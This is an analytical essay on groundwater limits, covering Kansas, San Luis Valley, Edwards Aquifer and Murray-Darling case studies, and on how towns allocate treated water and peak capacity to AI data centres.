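Irrigators in Sheridan County, in north-west Kansas, began meeting about their falling aquifer in November 2008. In 2012, Kansas passed a law that lets a local groundwater district propose a binding limit for part of its territory. The state enforces the limit on everyone there, including irrigators who opposed it. According to the Kansas Water Office's *Sheridan 6 LEMA Economic Analysis*, the law also protects irrigators from a stricter plan than the one they proposed. The final order for Sheridan 6, an area of 99 square miles with 185 irrigation wells, came in April 2013.

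Irrigators may each use 55 inches of water per acre over five years, an average of 11 inches a year. They can use more in a dry year and less in a wet one, or transfer some of their allowance to each other. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, compared these irrigators' water use with that of farmers 2 to 5 miles outside the boundary. The limit reduced use by 26 per cent. Most of the saving came from putting less water on the same crops, which costs a farmer less than leaving fields dry.

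The limit slowed the aquifer's decline but did not stop it. After five years, the water table was falling a third as fast, according to state geologists cited in Circle of Blue's *Kansas farmers cut Ogallala water use and still make money*. Irrigators have renewed the limit twice, and it now runs to the end of 2027.

Kansas also has a limit that the state imposed. In 1992 its chief engineer restricted pumping along Walnut Creek to protect a wetland, with the largest cuts for the most junior rights. This limit and the one in Sheridan 6 each reduced use by about 20 per cent from past levels. Lindamood and Sampson (2026), in *Groundwater Regulation and Land Market Outcomes in Irrigated Agriculture*, found that land at Walnut Creek sold for about 32 per cent less after the limit than comparable land elsewhere. Land in Sheridan 6 sold for 20 to 22 per cent more, but probably because it was better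 to start with. These results are weak evidence that farmers lose less under a limit of their own, because only five sales in Sheridan 6 took place after the limit began and few of the Walnut Creek sales came before it.

Other districts in Kansas have had much less success. Local groundwater districts date from 1972, but none restricted existing wells until Sheridan 6 in 2013. Perez-Quesada and Hendricks describe several later attempts in *Lessons from local governance and collective action efforts to manage irrigation withdrawals*. A district in west-central Kansas lost a vote on a 20 per cent cut in 2014, although the law did not require it to hold one. In the south-west, a survey in 2017 went badly and the plan stalled. A milder limit for the whole north-western district took effect in 2018. Some irrigators promptly sued, but a court upheld the limit the next year.

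Voluntary plans for irrigators won no more support than compulsory ones, perhaps because neighbours can pump whatever a volunteer saves. New Mexico is also relying on voluntary cuts to reduce its use of Rio Grande water, but these may not be enough, according to *The clock is ticking for New Mexico to cut Rio Grande water* (Pskowski, 2026).

Perez-Quesada and Hendricks judged four Kansas plans against Ostrom's eight principles. The plans mostly followed the principles, with some weakness in how they defined boundaries and allocations. Even so, they generally had not reduced water use by much. The principles may be better at describing schemes that have lasted than at predicting which new ones will save water.

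It is also unclear how large a cut the aquifer needs. One estimate for western Kansas is about 80 per cent, while another is 21 to 33 per cent. The district that voted against a limit in 2014 was considering one again in 2023. KCUR (2023) reported that many areas there had by then lost more than 80 per cent of their underground water.

### A fee in the San Luis Valley

Farmers in Colorado's San Luis Valley chose to charge themselves for water. In the drought that began in 2002, the valley's upper aquifer lost 740,000 acre-feet in three years, after losing 270,000 in the previous 26. Wells were also taking water from rivers in which other farmers held senior rights. The state had already begun closing wells elsewhere in Colorado. In 2006, a majority of landowners in one part of the valley, by both number and acreage, petitioned to form a self-governing area called Subdistrict 1.

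According to Smith and Andersson's *Conserving groundwater*, the irrigators preferred a fee to quotas because they needed money to compensate the senior holders and because it seemed fair that those who pumped more should pay more. In the 1990s the same valley had helped defeat, by nearly three to one, a proposed state fee of $40 an acre-foot that would have taken money out of the valley.

The fee started at $45 an acre-foot in 2011 and reached $150 in 2017. Pumping had previously cost between $25 and $55. Farmers get credit for river water that they let soak into the ground, so a farmer who puts in 100 acre-feet and pumps 110 pays the fee on only 10.

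*Responding to a Groundwater Crisis* (Smith, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) compared farms in Subdistrict 1 with others in the valley that did not yet pay the fee. Average pumping fell by 24 acre-feet per farm in Subdistrict 1 and rose by 55 on the other farms because river water was scarce. If the farms in Subdistrict 1 would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, the fee reduced their pumping by 79 acre-feet, or 30 per cent. A more detailed calculation gives 32 per cent. The main weakness is that pumping records go back only two years before the fee, which is a short period for checking whether pumping in the two groups had been following the same trend.

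A 1 per cent price increase reduced pumping by about 0.77 per cent, compared with a typical estimate of 0.16 per cent in earlier irrigation studies. But when the fee later rose to $150, the reduction in pumping stayed at around 30 per cent.

The aquifer has not recovered. The fee was too low for a period of repeated drought, and in 2023 the aquifer held 1.21 million acre-feet less than in 2000. Smith and Andersson estimate that it would have lost 2.38 million without the fee and related measures, though this rough figure ignores changes in recharge. *Irrigators' Perspectives on Water Management and Adaptation in the San Luis Valley* (Lauer, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that use must still fall by about a third over the next decade.

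The subdistrict now wants to charge $500 an acre-foot and limit pumping to the amount of river water that flows in, averaged over five years. Farmers with water to spare could sell credits to others, so the fee would work almost like a cap with tradable permits. So far, farmers have traded only about 1,700 acre-feet a year out of 300,000 pumped, because most found it simpler to pay the $150 fee.

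About 14 per cent of the land parcels have no river water, and their owners would have to buy credits or pay the fee for every acre-foot. A group of well owners argued in court that they would bear more than their share of the burden. Lopez (2026) reports in *Judge ends trial with exhortation to 'move forward'* that, after a four-week trial, the judge expected to start deliberating after Thanksgiving 2026. Whatever the judge decides, the case will probably go to the Colorado Supreme Court.

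### A cap that rose to meet the permits

The Edwards Aquifer supplies San Antonio and feeds springs where several endangered species live. The largest of the springs, Comal Springs, stopped flowing for months in 1956. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, sued the federal government in 1991 for failing to protect the species. Texas had left groundwater to the rule of capture, but under the threat of federal control it created the Edwards Aquifer Authority in 1993. Further lawsuits delayed the authority's work until 1996.

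The law set a cap of 450,000 acre-feet a year, which was to fall to 400,000 by 2008. It also promised permits based on past use, with a guaranteed minimum of two acre-feet for each acre a farmer had irrigated. The promised permits added up to far more than the cap. To keep to the cap, the authority would have had to cut permits or pay holders to give them up. Instead, in 2007 the legislature raised the cap to 572,000 acre-feet, enough to cover all the permits.

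The aquifer's protection now depends mainly on drought rules. When the water level or spring flow drops below set thresholds, all large permit holders must cut back, by up to 44 per cent in the worst stage. Comal Springs kept flowing through the severe drought of the early 2010s. San Antonio also uses much less water per person than in the 1980s, but the city had strong conservation programmes of its own, and no similar aquifer without a cap exists for comparison.

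Permit trading seems to have worked reasonably well. Farmers can sell or lease about half their allowance, and San Antonio has bought a lot of it. The rest must stay with the land, which protects farming communities but prevents some trades that both sides would want.

In 2012, the Texas Supreme Court ruled in a dispute over one farmer's permit that landowners own the water under their land. The state may therefore have to compensate them if a pumping limit goes too far. Texas could have avoided some of this trouble by adding up the claims to water before promising to honour them.

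### Unused rights in the Murray-Darling basin

The Murray and Darling rivers drain about a seventh of Australia, and five state and territory governments share responsibility for them. An audit in 1995 found that farmers were taking increasing amounts of water and that their existing licences would allow them to take still more. That year the governments capped the amount of water taken from the rivers, and in 1997 they made the cap permanent. The limit for each year was the amount that the dams, pumps and farms in place in 1993–94 would have used in that year's weather. The cap stopped the growth but did not reduce use to a level the rivers could sustain.

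Many licences had never been fully used. Australians call an unused licence a "sleeper". Sleepers did no harm while licences were hard to trade, but once trade became easier in the 1990s, their owners could sell their unused water to farmers who would use it.

Suppose 100 farmers have licences for 10 units each, but only 70 of them take any water. Use is 700 units, and the government caps it there. When trade opens, the other 30 sell to active farmers, who now want all 1,000 units. To stay within the cap, the government has to cut every licence to 7 units. Farmers who had always used their full 10 lose 3 and must buy the water back, while the 30 who had used none receive a windfall. An authority can prevent this by cancelling or reducing unused rights before it allows trade, but their owners will object.

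The cap also left out groundwater, and some farmers turned to wells when river water was short. Australia's Basin Plan of 2012 lowered the limits on river use and also limited groundwater use, starting in 2019. To meet these limits, the federal government had to recover about a fifth of the water users were taking. It bought rights from willing sellers and paid for more efficient irrigation systems, as part of a programme costing about A$13 billion. The efficiency projects have cost more than twice as much per litre recovered as buying rights.

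Trade was most useful in the drought of the 2000s. Farms used about two-thirds less water, but the value of their crops fell by much less. Rice growers, who can skip a year, sold water to owners of orchards and vineyards, whose trees and vines would otherwise have died. High crop prices also limited the fall in value.

### Wells and pumps that nobody counts

In 2017 Australian journalists reported that some large cotton farms in the north of the Murray-Darling basin were taking water illegally. A review by the basin authority found that meters covered only a quarter to a half of the river water taken there. The south, where most water trading takes place, had better meters. Even a strict cap may have little effect where use isn't measured.

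Spanish authorities declared the western La Mancha aquifer overexploited in 1987 and set yearly quotas, but farmers went on using thousands of unlicensed wells. Inspectors could not visit them all, and closing the wells would have ruined many small farms. Licensed farmers had little reason to keep to their quotas while their neighbours pumped without licences.

A formal settlement may leave it unclear who can enforce it. Du Bray et al. (2018) describe an agreement over Idaho's eastern Snake Plain aquifer that was flexible and perhaps sustainable but created a gap in enforcement authority. Across the United States, only 36 per cent of irrigation wells had meters in 2023, according to Smith and Andersson.

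California is now trying to limit groundwater use in nearly all its important basins at once. The Sustainable Groundwater Management Act, passed in 2014, requires local agencies to write and carry out plans. The most overdrawn basins have until 2040 to bring pumping into balance, and most of the others until 2042. The state judged the plans for six basins in the San Joaquin Valley inadequate in 2023. The following year it put two of them, Tulare Lake and Tule, on probation, which allows it to demand pumping reports and charge fees. A county farm bureau won an order blocking these measures in Tulare Lake, but an appeals court overturned it in October 2025.

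In 2026, the act is twelve years old, and the worst basins still have fourteen years to comply. Many landowners do not yet face a firm limit on their own wells. The act has produced agencies, plans and much better data, but it is too early to judge whether it has succeeded.

### Efficient irrigation instead of a cap

Governments often subsidise efficient irrigation equipment because farmers much prefer it to a limit on water use. Kansas paid farmers to replace ordinary sprinklers with ones that hang close to the crop and lose less water to wind and evaporation. Lisa Pfeiffer and C.-Y. Cynthia Lin studied the results in 2014, using records from thousands of wells in western Kansas. Farmers who switched pumped more groundwater than before, because the new sprinklers made irrigation more profitable and led them to irrigate more land and plant crops that need more water.

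Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose a farmer pumps 100 units of water, of which the crop takes up 80 and 20 seep back to the aquifer. A new irrigation system delivers 95 per cent of the water to the crop. If the crop still gets 80 units, pumping falls to about 84. But only about 4 units now seep back, so the aquifer still loses 80.

The farmer will probably give the crop more than 80 units, because each unit that reaches it now costs less to pump. If the farmer responds to price as farmers in the San Luis Valley did, the crop would get about 91 units. Pumping would still fall slightly, to 96, but the aquifer would lose 14 per cent more water than with the old system. Pumping would rise, as it did in Kansas, only if farmers responded more strongly, for example by changing crops.

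If the lost water had evaporated instead of seeping back, the new system could save some of it. Smith and Andersson note that researchers still disagree about how large the rebound usually is. Efficiency can still be useful despite the Kansas result. In Sheridan 6, farmers had good reason to use less water per acre, and the limit already in place kept them from using the savings to increase their total. A town that accepts efficient cooling from data centres instead of a cap risks a similar rebound.

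### How long agreement took

Most of these schemes needed years of argument before a limit or fee took effect.

| Place | First formal step | Limit or fee | What pushed users to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raymond Basin | 1937 | 1944 | Lawsuit by the largest pumper |
| West Basin | 1945 | 1961 | Lawsuit, seawater in wells |
| Mojave | 1966 | 1996 | Two rounds of lawsuits |
| Edwards Aquifer | 1991 | 2007 (final cap) | Endangered-species lawsuit |
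| Murray-Darling | 1995 | 1997 (permanent cap) | Government audit |
| San Luis Valley | 2006 | 2011 | Drought, threat to close wells |
| Sheridan 6 | 2008 | 2013 | Falling water table |

Australia was quickest because its first cap took almost nothing from active users. The lower limits came 22 years later. Sheridan 6 was also quick, because it is small, its farmers mostly grow the same crop, and they wrote the rule themselves. An equal quota would have suited the San Luis Valley less well, since its farms grow a wider range of crops and differ in how much river water they have.

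Outside pressure seems to matter at least as much as local goodwill. In most of these places, users agreed because a court or a government might otherwise have imposed something worse. Their agreements were also binding, and even the Kansas farmers, who come closest to governing themselves, relied on the state to enforce their limit.

Meters and bans on new users are almost as common. Kansas stopped allowing new wells in the north-west before it limited existing ones, and Colorado did the same in the San Luis Valley. An appeals court in Arizona has upheld the state's power to block expanded irrigation in some areas (Fischer 2026, *Court sides with Arizona in key ruling for groundwater regulation*). Without that power, newcomers can take whatever water existing users save. Flexible limits also help. Sheridan 6 averages use over five years, and the Mojave, Edwards and Murray-Darling schemes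 let users trade.

Full records of costs are rare. The Mojave's initial set-up cost $40 million, less than a tenth of the estimated gain, but that figure excludes later costs. Farm values in San Luis Valley's Subdistrict 1 fell after it formed, as buyers were pessimistic about its effects. Values recovered most of the loss once the fee began, but remain about 6 per cent below their old level.

These cases probably make caps look better than they are. Researchers can measure a cap's effect only where there are records of pumping, and a place with good records has already solved a large part of the problem. Places that never reached agreement have no cap to evaluate. Edwards and Guilfoos examined ten major groundwater basins on six continents and found that many with falling water tables were still open access in practice, because coordinating so many users cost too much.

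Kansas gives a fairer idea of the odds of success, since its districts share one aquifer and one set of state laws, and several proposals there failed or met strong resistance. However, the Mojave would have looked like a failure in 1980, and it now provides some of the best evidence in favour of groundwater markets.

### When the users are a few mobile firms

A farmer who overpumps soon suffers from it, and so do the neighbours. In the San Luis Valley, pumping by neighbours within a quarter of a mile caused 53 per cent of the yearly fall in the water level under an average well, so every farmer had something to gain if the others cut back. About 70 per cent of the valley's farmers lived on their farms, and many had shared irrigation ditches for years before the crisis. Their wealth was in land that would lose value if the water ran out.

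Farmers in Kansas could vote against a limit, but they couldn't move their land. A data-centre company has much less at stake in any one basin, because it can build its next site elsewhere.

The company can also afford to ignore a fee that would ruin a farm. At the San Luis Valley's proposed fee of $500 an acre-foot, a site that pumped five million gallons a day would pay $2.8 million a year, far less than the cost of its electricity. A farmer in the valley who has no river water and pumps two acre-feet for each acre would pay $1,000 an acre, while an average acre of crops there brings in about $690. Farmers' strong response to price is therefore poor evidence that a similar fee would restrain AI companies. A fixed cap would limit pumping regardless of how much they were willing to pay.

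Negotiating with five companies, however, takes far less time than negotiating with the West Basin's 500 pumpers. Tradable rights could also give a company that may move away a reason to care about the aquifer's future. A company that owns a permanent share of the capped total can sell it when it leaves, and buyers will pay more if the cap has held.

Lawsuits and threats of state control worked on farmers partly because they could not move elsewhere. A company choosing between several basins would respond the same way only if the pressure came from an authority that covers all of them.

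## How water is allocated to data centres

Most American data centres buy treated water from a town or county utility, and few deal directly with an authority that manages a river or an aquifer. The utility decides how much water it can spare. Its tightest limit is usually the amount it can treat and deliver on the hottest days, because that is when data centres need the most water for cooling.

### Evaporation saves electricity

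Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, explains that air or a liquid first carries heat away from the servers. In many large data centres, the heat then passes to a second loop of water, which a refrigeration machine called a chiller keeps cold. A third loop carries the heat outdoors.

Most of the evaporation happens in that last loop. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of outside air, and the part that evaporates cools the rest. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over sealed pipes, like a car radiator, and evaporates no water. But it can only cool the liquid to within about 5°C of the air temperature. If the servers can run on liquid at 45°C, as some newer AI servers may, a dry cooler is enough until the air reaches 40°C. Above that, the site needs either some evaporative cooling or a chiller, which uses a lot of electricity.

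The term "closed loop" can mislead, since it may describe only the pipes nearest the servers. Meta says that its data centre under construction in Lebanon, Indiana, recirculates water in a closed loop. Han and colleagues point out that the site has also secured 8 million gallons of water a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

Amazon says that evaporation will cut electricity demand at its Louisiana data centres by 25 to 35 per cent at summer peaks, compared with dry cooling. Han and colleagues give a wider range of 10 to 35 per cent. If a site's servers draw 100 MW and evaporative cooling brings the total to 108 MW, the wider range implies that the site would draw between 120 and 166 MW with dry cooling on the hottest afternoons. The upper figure seems high, since cooling would take two-thirds as much power as the servers. Over a year, the difference is much smaller. One Google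 site in Nevada that mostly avoids evaporation uses 6 to 10 per cent more electricity for the same computing load than another that relies on it.

Power stations also consume water, so dry cooling at data centres moves some water use to them. In *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi and Dominici (2026) estimated that 472 large American sites account for about 300 billion litres a year, three-quarters of it from generating their electricity. Nearly half of the water attributed to generation evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams, and researchers disagree about whether to count it. Without that evaporation, generation still makes up 63 per cent of the reduced total.

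On these figures, an average site evaporates about 0.64 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it uses, and generating that electricity consumes another 1.9 litres. If dry cooling raises yearly electricity use by 10 per cent, it saves 0.64 litres on site and adds about 0.2 litres at power stations, so it saves water overall. The result depends on the region. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, gives the water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated as 2.1 gallons in the Pacific Northwest, which has many dams, and 0.13 gallons in California. In the Northwest, the extra electricity would consume about 0.8 litres, more than the site saved. But the reservoirs there would lose most of that water whether or not a data centre bought the power.

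In either region, dry cooling helps a town that is short of treated water, because power stations mostly use untreated water from other sources. But it can still strain the grid or reduce the water in a river elsewhere.

### The hottest day of the year

Engineers measure how uneven water use is with a peaking factor, which is the highest day's use divided by the average day's use. A utility's customers other than data centres typically have a combined peaking factor of 1.5 to 2.5. Han and colleagues estimate that data centres mostly range from 3 to 10, although sites that rely on cooling towers all year can be closer to 2.

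Peak-day water use is highest relative to the daily average at sites that use dry cooling most of the time and add evaporation in hot weather, often for only 5 to 15 per cent of the year. At one such site in Iowa, use in the peak month was 4.3 times the monthly average. Han and colleagues multiplied this by 1.5, a minimum factor that regulators use to convert peak-month use to peak-day use, and estimated that peak-day use was about 6.5 times the average. For a site in Wisconsin, Microsoft asked for capacity of 0.7 million gallons a day, about 30 times the 23,000 gallons it expects the site to use on an average day.

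A company can therefore save a lot of water over the year without helping the utility much. Suppose a site with cooling towers uses 1 MGD on average and has a peaking factor of 2.2, so it needs 2.2 MGD of capacity. If it switches to dry cooling with evaporation on hot days, its average might fall to 0.3 MGD while its peaking factor rises to 6.5. Yearly use would fall by 70 per cent, but the site would still need 1.95 MGD of capacity, only 11 per cent less than before.

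Storage tanks can cover a few hours of high demand but not a heatwave that lasts for weeks. Many utilities also have little spare treatment capacity. In a 2006 survey by the US Environmental Protection Agency, the latest of its kind, systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day more than their customers used on the peak day. A fairly ordinary data centre with 100 MW of servers needs roughly 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate, so it could use all of such a system's spare capacity.

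### How much capacity the country would need

Han and colleagues estimated how much peak-day capacity American data centres will need by 2030. They took projections of the electricity that servers will use from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and extended them by two years. They then used the 2024 reports of twelve companies to work out how much water data centres evaporate per kilowatt-hour of computing and how much they withdraw in order to do so. The last step is

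peak-day capacity = peaking factor × yearly withdrawal / 365

With slow growth, average withdrawals rise from 68 million gallons per day (MGD) in 2024 to 223 MGD in 2030. Han and colleagues assume a peaking factor of 4.5, so the increase of 155 MGD requires 697 MGD of new capacity. Fast growth requires 1,451 MGD. At $10 million to $40 million per MGD, the new capacity would be worth between $7 billion and $58 billion. If data centres use 10 per cent less water per kilowatt-hour each year, they need only 227 to 604 MGD of new capacity.

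Han and colleagues compare the higher totals, which measure peak capacity, with New York City's supply of about 1,000 MGD, which measures average use. On an average day in 2030, the country's data centres would withdraw between 223 and 402 MGD. The result depends heavily on the peaking factor. The combined factor for Northern Virginia's data centres is about 3.6, which would lower the 697 MGD figure to 558 MGD. Han and colleagues chose 4.5 because companies reserve more than they expect to use, and plans for new sites often imply 6 to 8. Some of the capacity may already exist.

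Nationally, data centres would account for about 1 per cent of withdrawals from public water systems in 2030, but 4 to 7 per cent of consumption, because they evaporate most of the water they withdraw. Seven of the twelve companies did not report how much they evaporate, so Han and colleagues assumed that they evaporate 75 per cent. The other five reported between 72 and 91 per cent.

Moving withdrawal rights for 1 million gallons per day (MGD) from ordinary customers to a data centre raises consumption from 0.12 to 0.75 MGD, which leaves people downstream with about 700 acre-feet less water a year. If the rights limit only average use, the treatment plant also needs more capacity. Ordinary customers whose peak use is twice their average need 2 MGD of capacity, while a data centre whose peak is 4.5 times its average needs 4.5 MGD.

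### Measures for a single site

National totals are of little use to a town deciding on one application. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, propose a Water Consumption Impact index:

index = (W / K) × r × PF

W is the site's average daily withdrawal, r is the share of that withdrawal consumed, PF is the peaking factor, and K is the most the host utility can deliver in a day. The index is therefore the site's consumption on its peak day as a share of the utility's total capacity. The table gives the results for ten sites.

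| Site | Utility's capacity, MGD | Peaking factor | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon, Indiana (Meta) | 4.6 | 6.3 | 134% |
| Council Bluffs, Iowa (Google) | 30 | 6.5 | 60% |
| Mayes County, Oklahoma (Google) | 10 | 2.5, assumed | 57% |
| The Dalles, Oregon (Google) | 4.5 | 2.21 | 49% |
| Douglas County, Georgia (Google) | 8 | 2.5, assumed | 31% |
| Mount Pleasant area, Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 2 | 30 | 27% |
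| Botetourt County, Virginia (Google) | 28 | 2.5, assumed | 14% |
| Midlothian, Texas (Google) | 36 | 2.5, assumed | 3.5% |
| Memphis, Tennessee (xAI) | 258 | 4.5, assumed | 1.3% |
| Henderson, Nevada (Google) | 900 | 2.5, assumed | 0.2% |

The figure for Lebanon compares a campus that is still under construction with the city's current water system. The index is 25 per cent when measured against the district's planned supply of 25 MGD. The demand is also an estimate, based on 1 GW of servers and an assumed rate of water use. The factor for Council Bluffs comes from a different site, in West Des Moines. With the default of 2.5 that the paper uses elsewhere, the result would be 23 per cent instead of 60.

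The index would also serve its stated purpose better if it compared peak withdrawal with capacity, because a treatment plant has to deliver all the water a site withdraws, including the part that later goes down the drain. On that basis The Dalles is at 62 per cent rather than 49. The index also leaves out what other customers need. Taking 30 per cent of capacity is harmless if other customers leave half of it unused, but a serious problem if they leave only a tenth.

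Rivers need a separate measure. The Hydrological Stress Index, which Akinade and colleagues take from related work by Amanambu, divides a withdrawal by the river flow available in a drought, after setting some aside for the environment. If Q is the drought flow and the environment keeps 30 per cent, this is roughly

stress = W / 0.7Q

A standard 250 MW site scores close to zero at The Dalles, on the huge Columbia River, and 43 per cent in Phoenix. The scores for cumulative demand are 103 per cent in Phoenix and 60 per cent in San Antonio. A score above 100 per cent means that users want more water than the river can supply in a drought. A city can exceed 100 per cent for a time by drawing on reservoirs or importing water from another basin, as Phoenix does from the Colorado River.

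The Dalles has plenty of river water but not enough capacity to treat and store it. Phoenix has good pipes, but its river supply is too small. Treatment capacity alone doesn't show whether a region has enough water. In Henderson, the data centre's demand is tiny compared with the 900 million gallons a day that the regional plants can treat, yet southern Nevada is so short of water that it has banned evaporative cooling in new developments.

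Another approach weights each litre by local scarcity. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) multiplies the water a site consumes by a factor based on how much water a county has left after human and ecosystem needs are met. The factor varies a lot from month to month, so a litre can count for much more in one season than another. This helps a company choose where and when to run its computers, but a utility cannot tell from a weighted total whether it can serve one more customer.

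### What operators do not disclose

Most companies publish only a yearly water total for all their data centres combined, if they publish one at all. They rarely disclose peak use at each site, which is the figure a utility most needs. The University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* counts data centres among the least transparent industrial water users. *Data Centers Water Footprint* (Privette, Barros and Cai, 2026) also finds major gaps in what operators report.

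Some operators and local governments treat data centres' water figures as trade secrets. Citizens' groups have sued for basic information about a Google site in South Carolina and a Microsoft site in Wisconsin. Even a published number can be ambiguous. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, which had less than 2 million gallons a day left, a developer asked for 1.2 million, reportedly for cooling, and later told the state that the water was for fighting fires.

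Masanet reviewed 31 studies of data centres' water use and found that differences in study design could change an estimate for the United States by a factor of about 24. Disclosure by the big operators would reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, because the country may also have around 13,000 mid-sized data centres run by companies outside the technology industry.

Low recorded water use can also be a sign of scarcity. Many data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling, partly because newer equipment allows it and perhaps partly because the utility had too little capacity when they connected. Han and colleagues calculate that the utility could run short on the hottest days if they all used evaporative cooling. If researchers count such sites as needing no water, they miss the demand that would appear as soon as the utility expanded.

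The least certain figures on water use may matter most in small places. Next 10's *California cannot manage what it cannot measure* reports that until about 2020 almost all of California's data centres were in established technology hubs such as Santa Clara and Los Angeles. Since then, developers have proposed and built more large data centres in outlying areas, where water systems are smaller and depend on groundwater.

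### Contracts with utilities

A data centre usually gets its water by contract with a utility. The utility subtracts what customers use and what it has already promised from its total capacity, then reserves part of the remainder for the applicant. A reservation reduces what later applicants can get even if its holder never uses it. Water is therefore allocated first come, first served, which gives companies a reason to ask early and ask for too much. Companies often reserve more than they expect to need, to guard against extreme heat or faster growth.

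Lebanon, a city of about 18,000 people near Indianapolis, allocated Meta 8 million gallons per day (MGD) of water and 4 MGD of wastewater capacity in an agreement dated November 2025. The city does not have that water yet. A project costing more than $1 billion, partly financed by the state, will bring 25 MGD to a new industrial district. Meta's allocation is 32 per cent of that supply, probably the largest share in the district. It becomes available in 2031, and Meta may be unable to run its site at full capacity until then. Lebanon has signed similar agreements with others, including the drug company Eli Lilly and a hospital.

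This arrangement divides a fixed amount of water among named users before anyone takes it, which many places don't do. But the amount comes from a decision about how large a project to build. Contracts between Lebanon and its customers cannot settle whether the distant source can spare 25 million gallons a day in a drought.

Newton County, Georgia, has no such project and could not accommodate a request for 6 MGD that it received in 2025. Customers there still face higher bills, because the county needs new infrastructure for industrial demand and other growth. Unless it found outside funding, the county expected to raise water rates by 33 per cent over two years, compared with about 2 per cent in a typical year.

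In The Dalles, the limit on water supply is partly legal. The city's 2024 water plan gives its dependable supply as 4.5 million gallons a day, and Google's site used an average of about 1.3 million gallons a day that year. The city wants to enlarge a reservoir to support growth, but the reservoir is on federal land, so enlarging it requires an environmental review and federal approval. City officials are considering asking for legislation to transfer the land to the city, which could be quicker.

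Botetourt County, in western Virginia, has promised Google 2 million gallons of water a day, rising to as much as 8 million. The full amount would reportedly be 30 times the use of the largest current customer, a bottling plant. In their agreement, the county and the regional water authority acknowledge that the expansion "will impair economic and other development opportunities" in places that share the supply. The agreement also requires the authority to find new sources decades earlier than it had planned. Finding a source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

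### Who pays for new works

State laws often require a large user to pay a proportional share of the cost of new water works. In Leesburg, Virginia, Microsoft agreed to pay $25 million to secure about 0.64 million gallons a day. Google is expected to pay for roughly $300 million of works in Botetourt County, and Amazon has promised up to $400 million in Louisiana.

A data centre's share of the water system's costs depends on what the utility measures. The Wisconsin site that uses 23,000 gallons on an average day and reserves 700,000 gallons a day would pay 30 times as much under a charge based on peak capacity as under one based on yearly use. A charge based on yearly use would leave households to pay for pipes that are nearly idle for most of the year.

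The full charge protects other customers from the bill, but it is unlikely to restrain demand, because a company in a hurry will pay it. Lebanon's new supply cost $560 million for 25 million gallons a day, not counting pipes and wastewater treatment. At that rate, 8 million gallons a day comes to about $180 million, or roughly 2 per cent of the more than $10 billion that Meta's campus there will cost.

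A data centre may also pay less for water than its neighbours do. In Mesa, Arizona, Google pays $6.08 per thousand gallons and residents pay $10.80, according to an advocacy group's comparison that Akinade and colleagues cite. Large users often cost less per gallon to serve, but a price based on the average cost of supply gives a company no particular reason to use less on the hottest day.

### Permits judged one at a time

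Permits for taking water from rivers and aquifers could in principle control the total amount withdrawn. But Akinade and colleagues found that authorities usually assess each data centre separately, even where many share a river. They also report that, as of 2025, no jurisdiction had a water permit category specifically for data centres.

The Potomac basin, around Washington, is an example of what this can miss. Data centres there account for about 1 per cent of withdrawals in the metropolitan area, but 9 per cent of consumption over the year and up to 12 per cent in summer, when the river is lowest. None of the more than 290 sites would look important on its own.

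Rules on private wells also do not cover most data centres. Google's site in Mayes County, Oklahoma, for example, gets its water from a public authority. If a state requires permits only from those who pump or divert water themselves, a company can avoid needing one by buying water from a utility. The utility needs the permit instead, and it may have obtained one years earlier to serve a growing population. To close this gap, the state would have to review the utility's rights again when a large new customer arrives, or require approval for large connections as well as for wells.

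Some utilities have started to set conditions on data centres' water use. West Des Moines Water Works said in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they could greatly reduce their peak use. Thames Water, which serves London, has discussed restricting data centres' use during the hottest periods. These conditions rightly target peak use, but they still apply to one site at a time.

### Offsets and recycled water

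Several technology companies have promised to become "water positive" by returning more water than they consume, for instance by restoring wetlands. Akinade and colleagues object that companies report these benefits over wide areas, so the water may return to a different river or in a different season. Han and colleagues add that even a local wetland does not help a treatment plant that is already at full capacity in July.

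Fixing leaks is a better offset, because it recovers treated water in the same pipes. American utilities lose about a fifth of the water they treat to leaks and other causes. If a town treats 20 MGD and leaks a fifth of it, stopping a quarter of that leakage would free 1 MGD, even on the hottest days. AI software can help find leaks, and pilot projects have had good results. But Akinade and colleagues found no peer-reviewed study showing that such savings had offset a data centre's water use in the same community.

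Data centres can also cool with recycled wastewater instead of drinking water, as Amazon already does at 24 locations. This reduces demand on the drinking-water plant but not necessarily on the river. If the town used to return its treated wastewater to the river and a data centre now evaporates it, people downstream lose that flow.

Offsets could work under a cap if the authority credited only water returned to the same system during a shortage. Without a cap, total use can still grow even if companies offset every new site, wherever the offsets return less water than the sites use.

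### Building new capacity

Han and colleagues suggest that data centres become "pipe neutral" by adding as much capacity as they use. They propose a score for this:

score = (capacity added − capacity allocated) / capacity available

Suppose a town has 2 million gallons per day (MGD) of spare water capacity and a data centre reserves 1.2 MGD. If the company adds no capacity, the score is −0.6, because it has taken 60 per cent of what the town had available for growth. If the company pays for 1.2 MGD of new capacity, the score is zero, because the town has as much to spare as before.

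This is fair to the town's other customers, and a zero score is a much clearer commitment than "water positive". But it is almost the opposite of a cap, because the limit rises with each applicant. Texas did something similar when it raised the Edwards Aquifer cap to cover all the permits. New pipes do not add water to a river, so sites with zero scores could together drain a source that each had paid to reach. The works also take years to build, so the score should count only capacity that exists when the data centre opens.

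### Reporting laws

By Masanet's count, American legislators and officials at all levels have introduced more than 120 policies on data centres' water use since January 2025. *Thirst for Data* (2026), from the University of Colorado's Getches-Wilkinson Center, sorts the state measures into four kinds: reporting, conservation, incentives, and requirements tied to prior appropriation, which ranks water rights by age.

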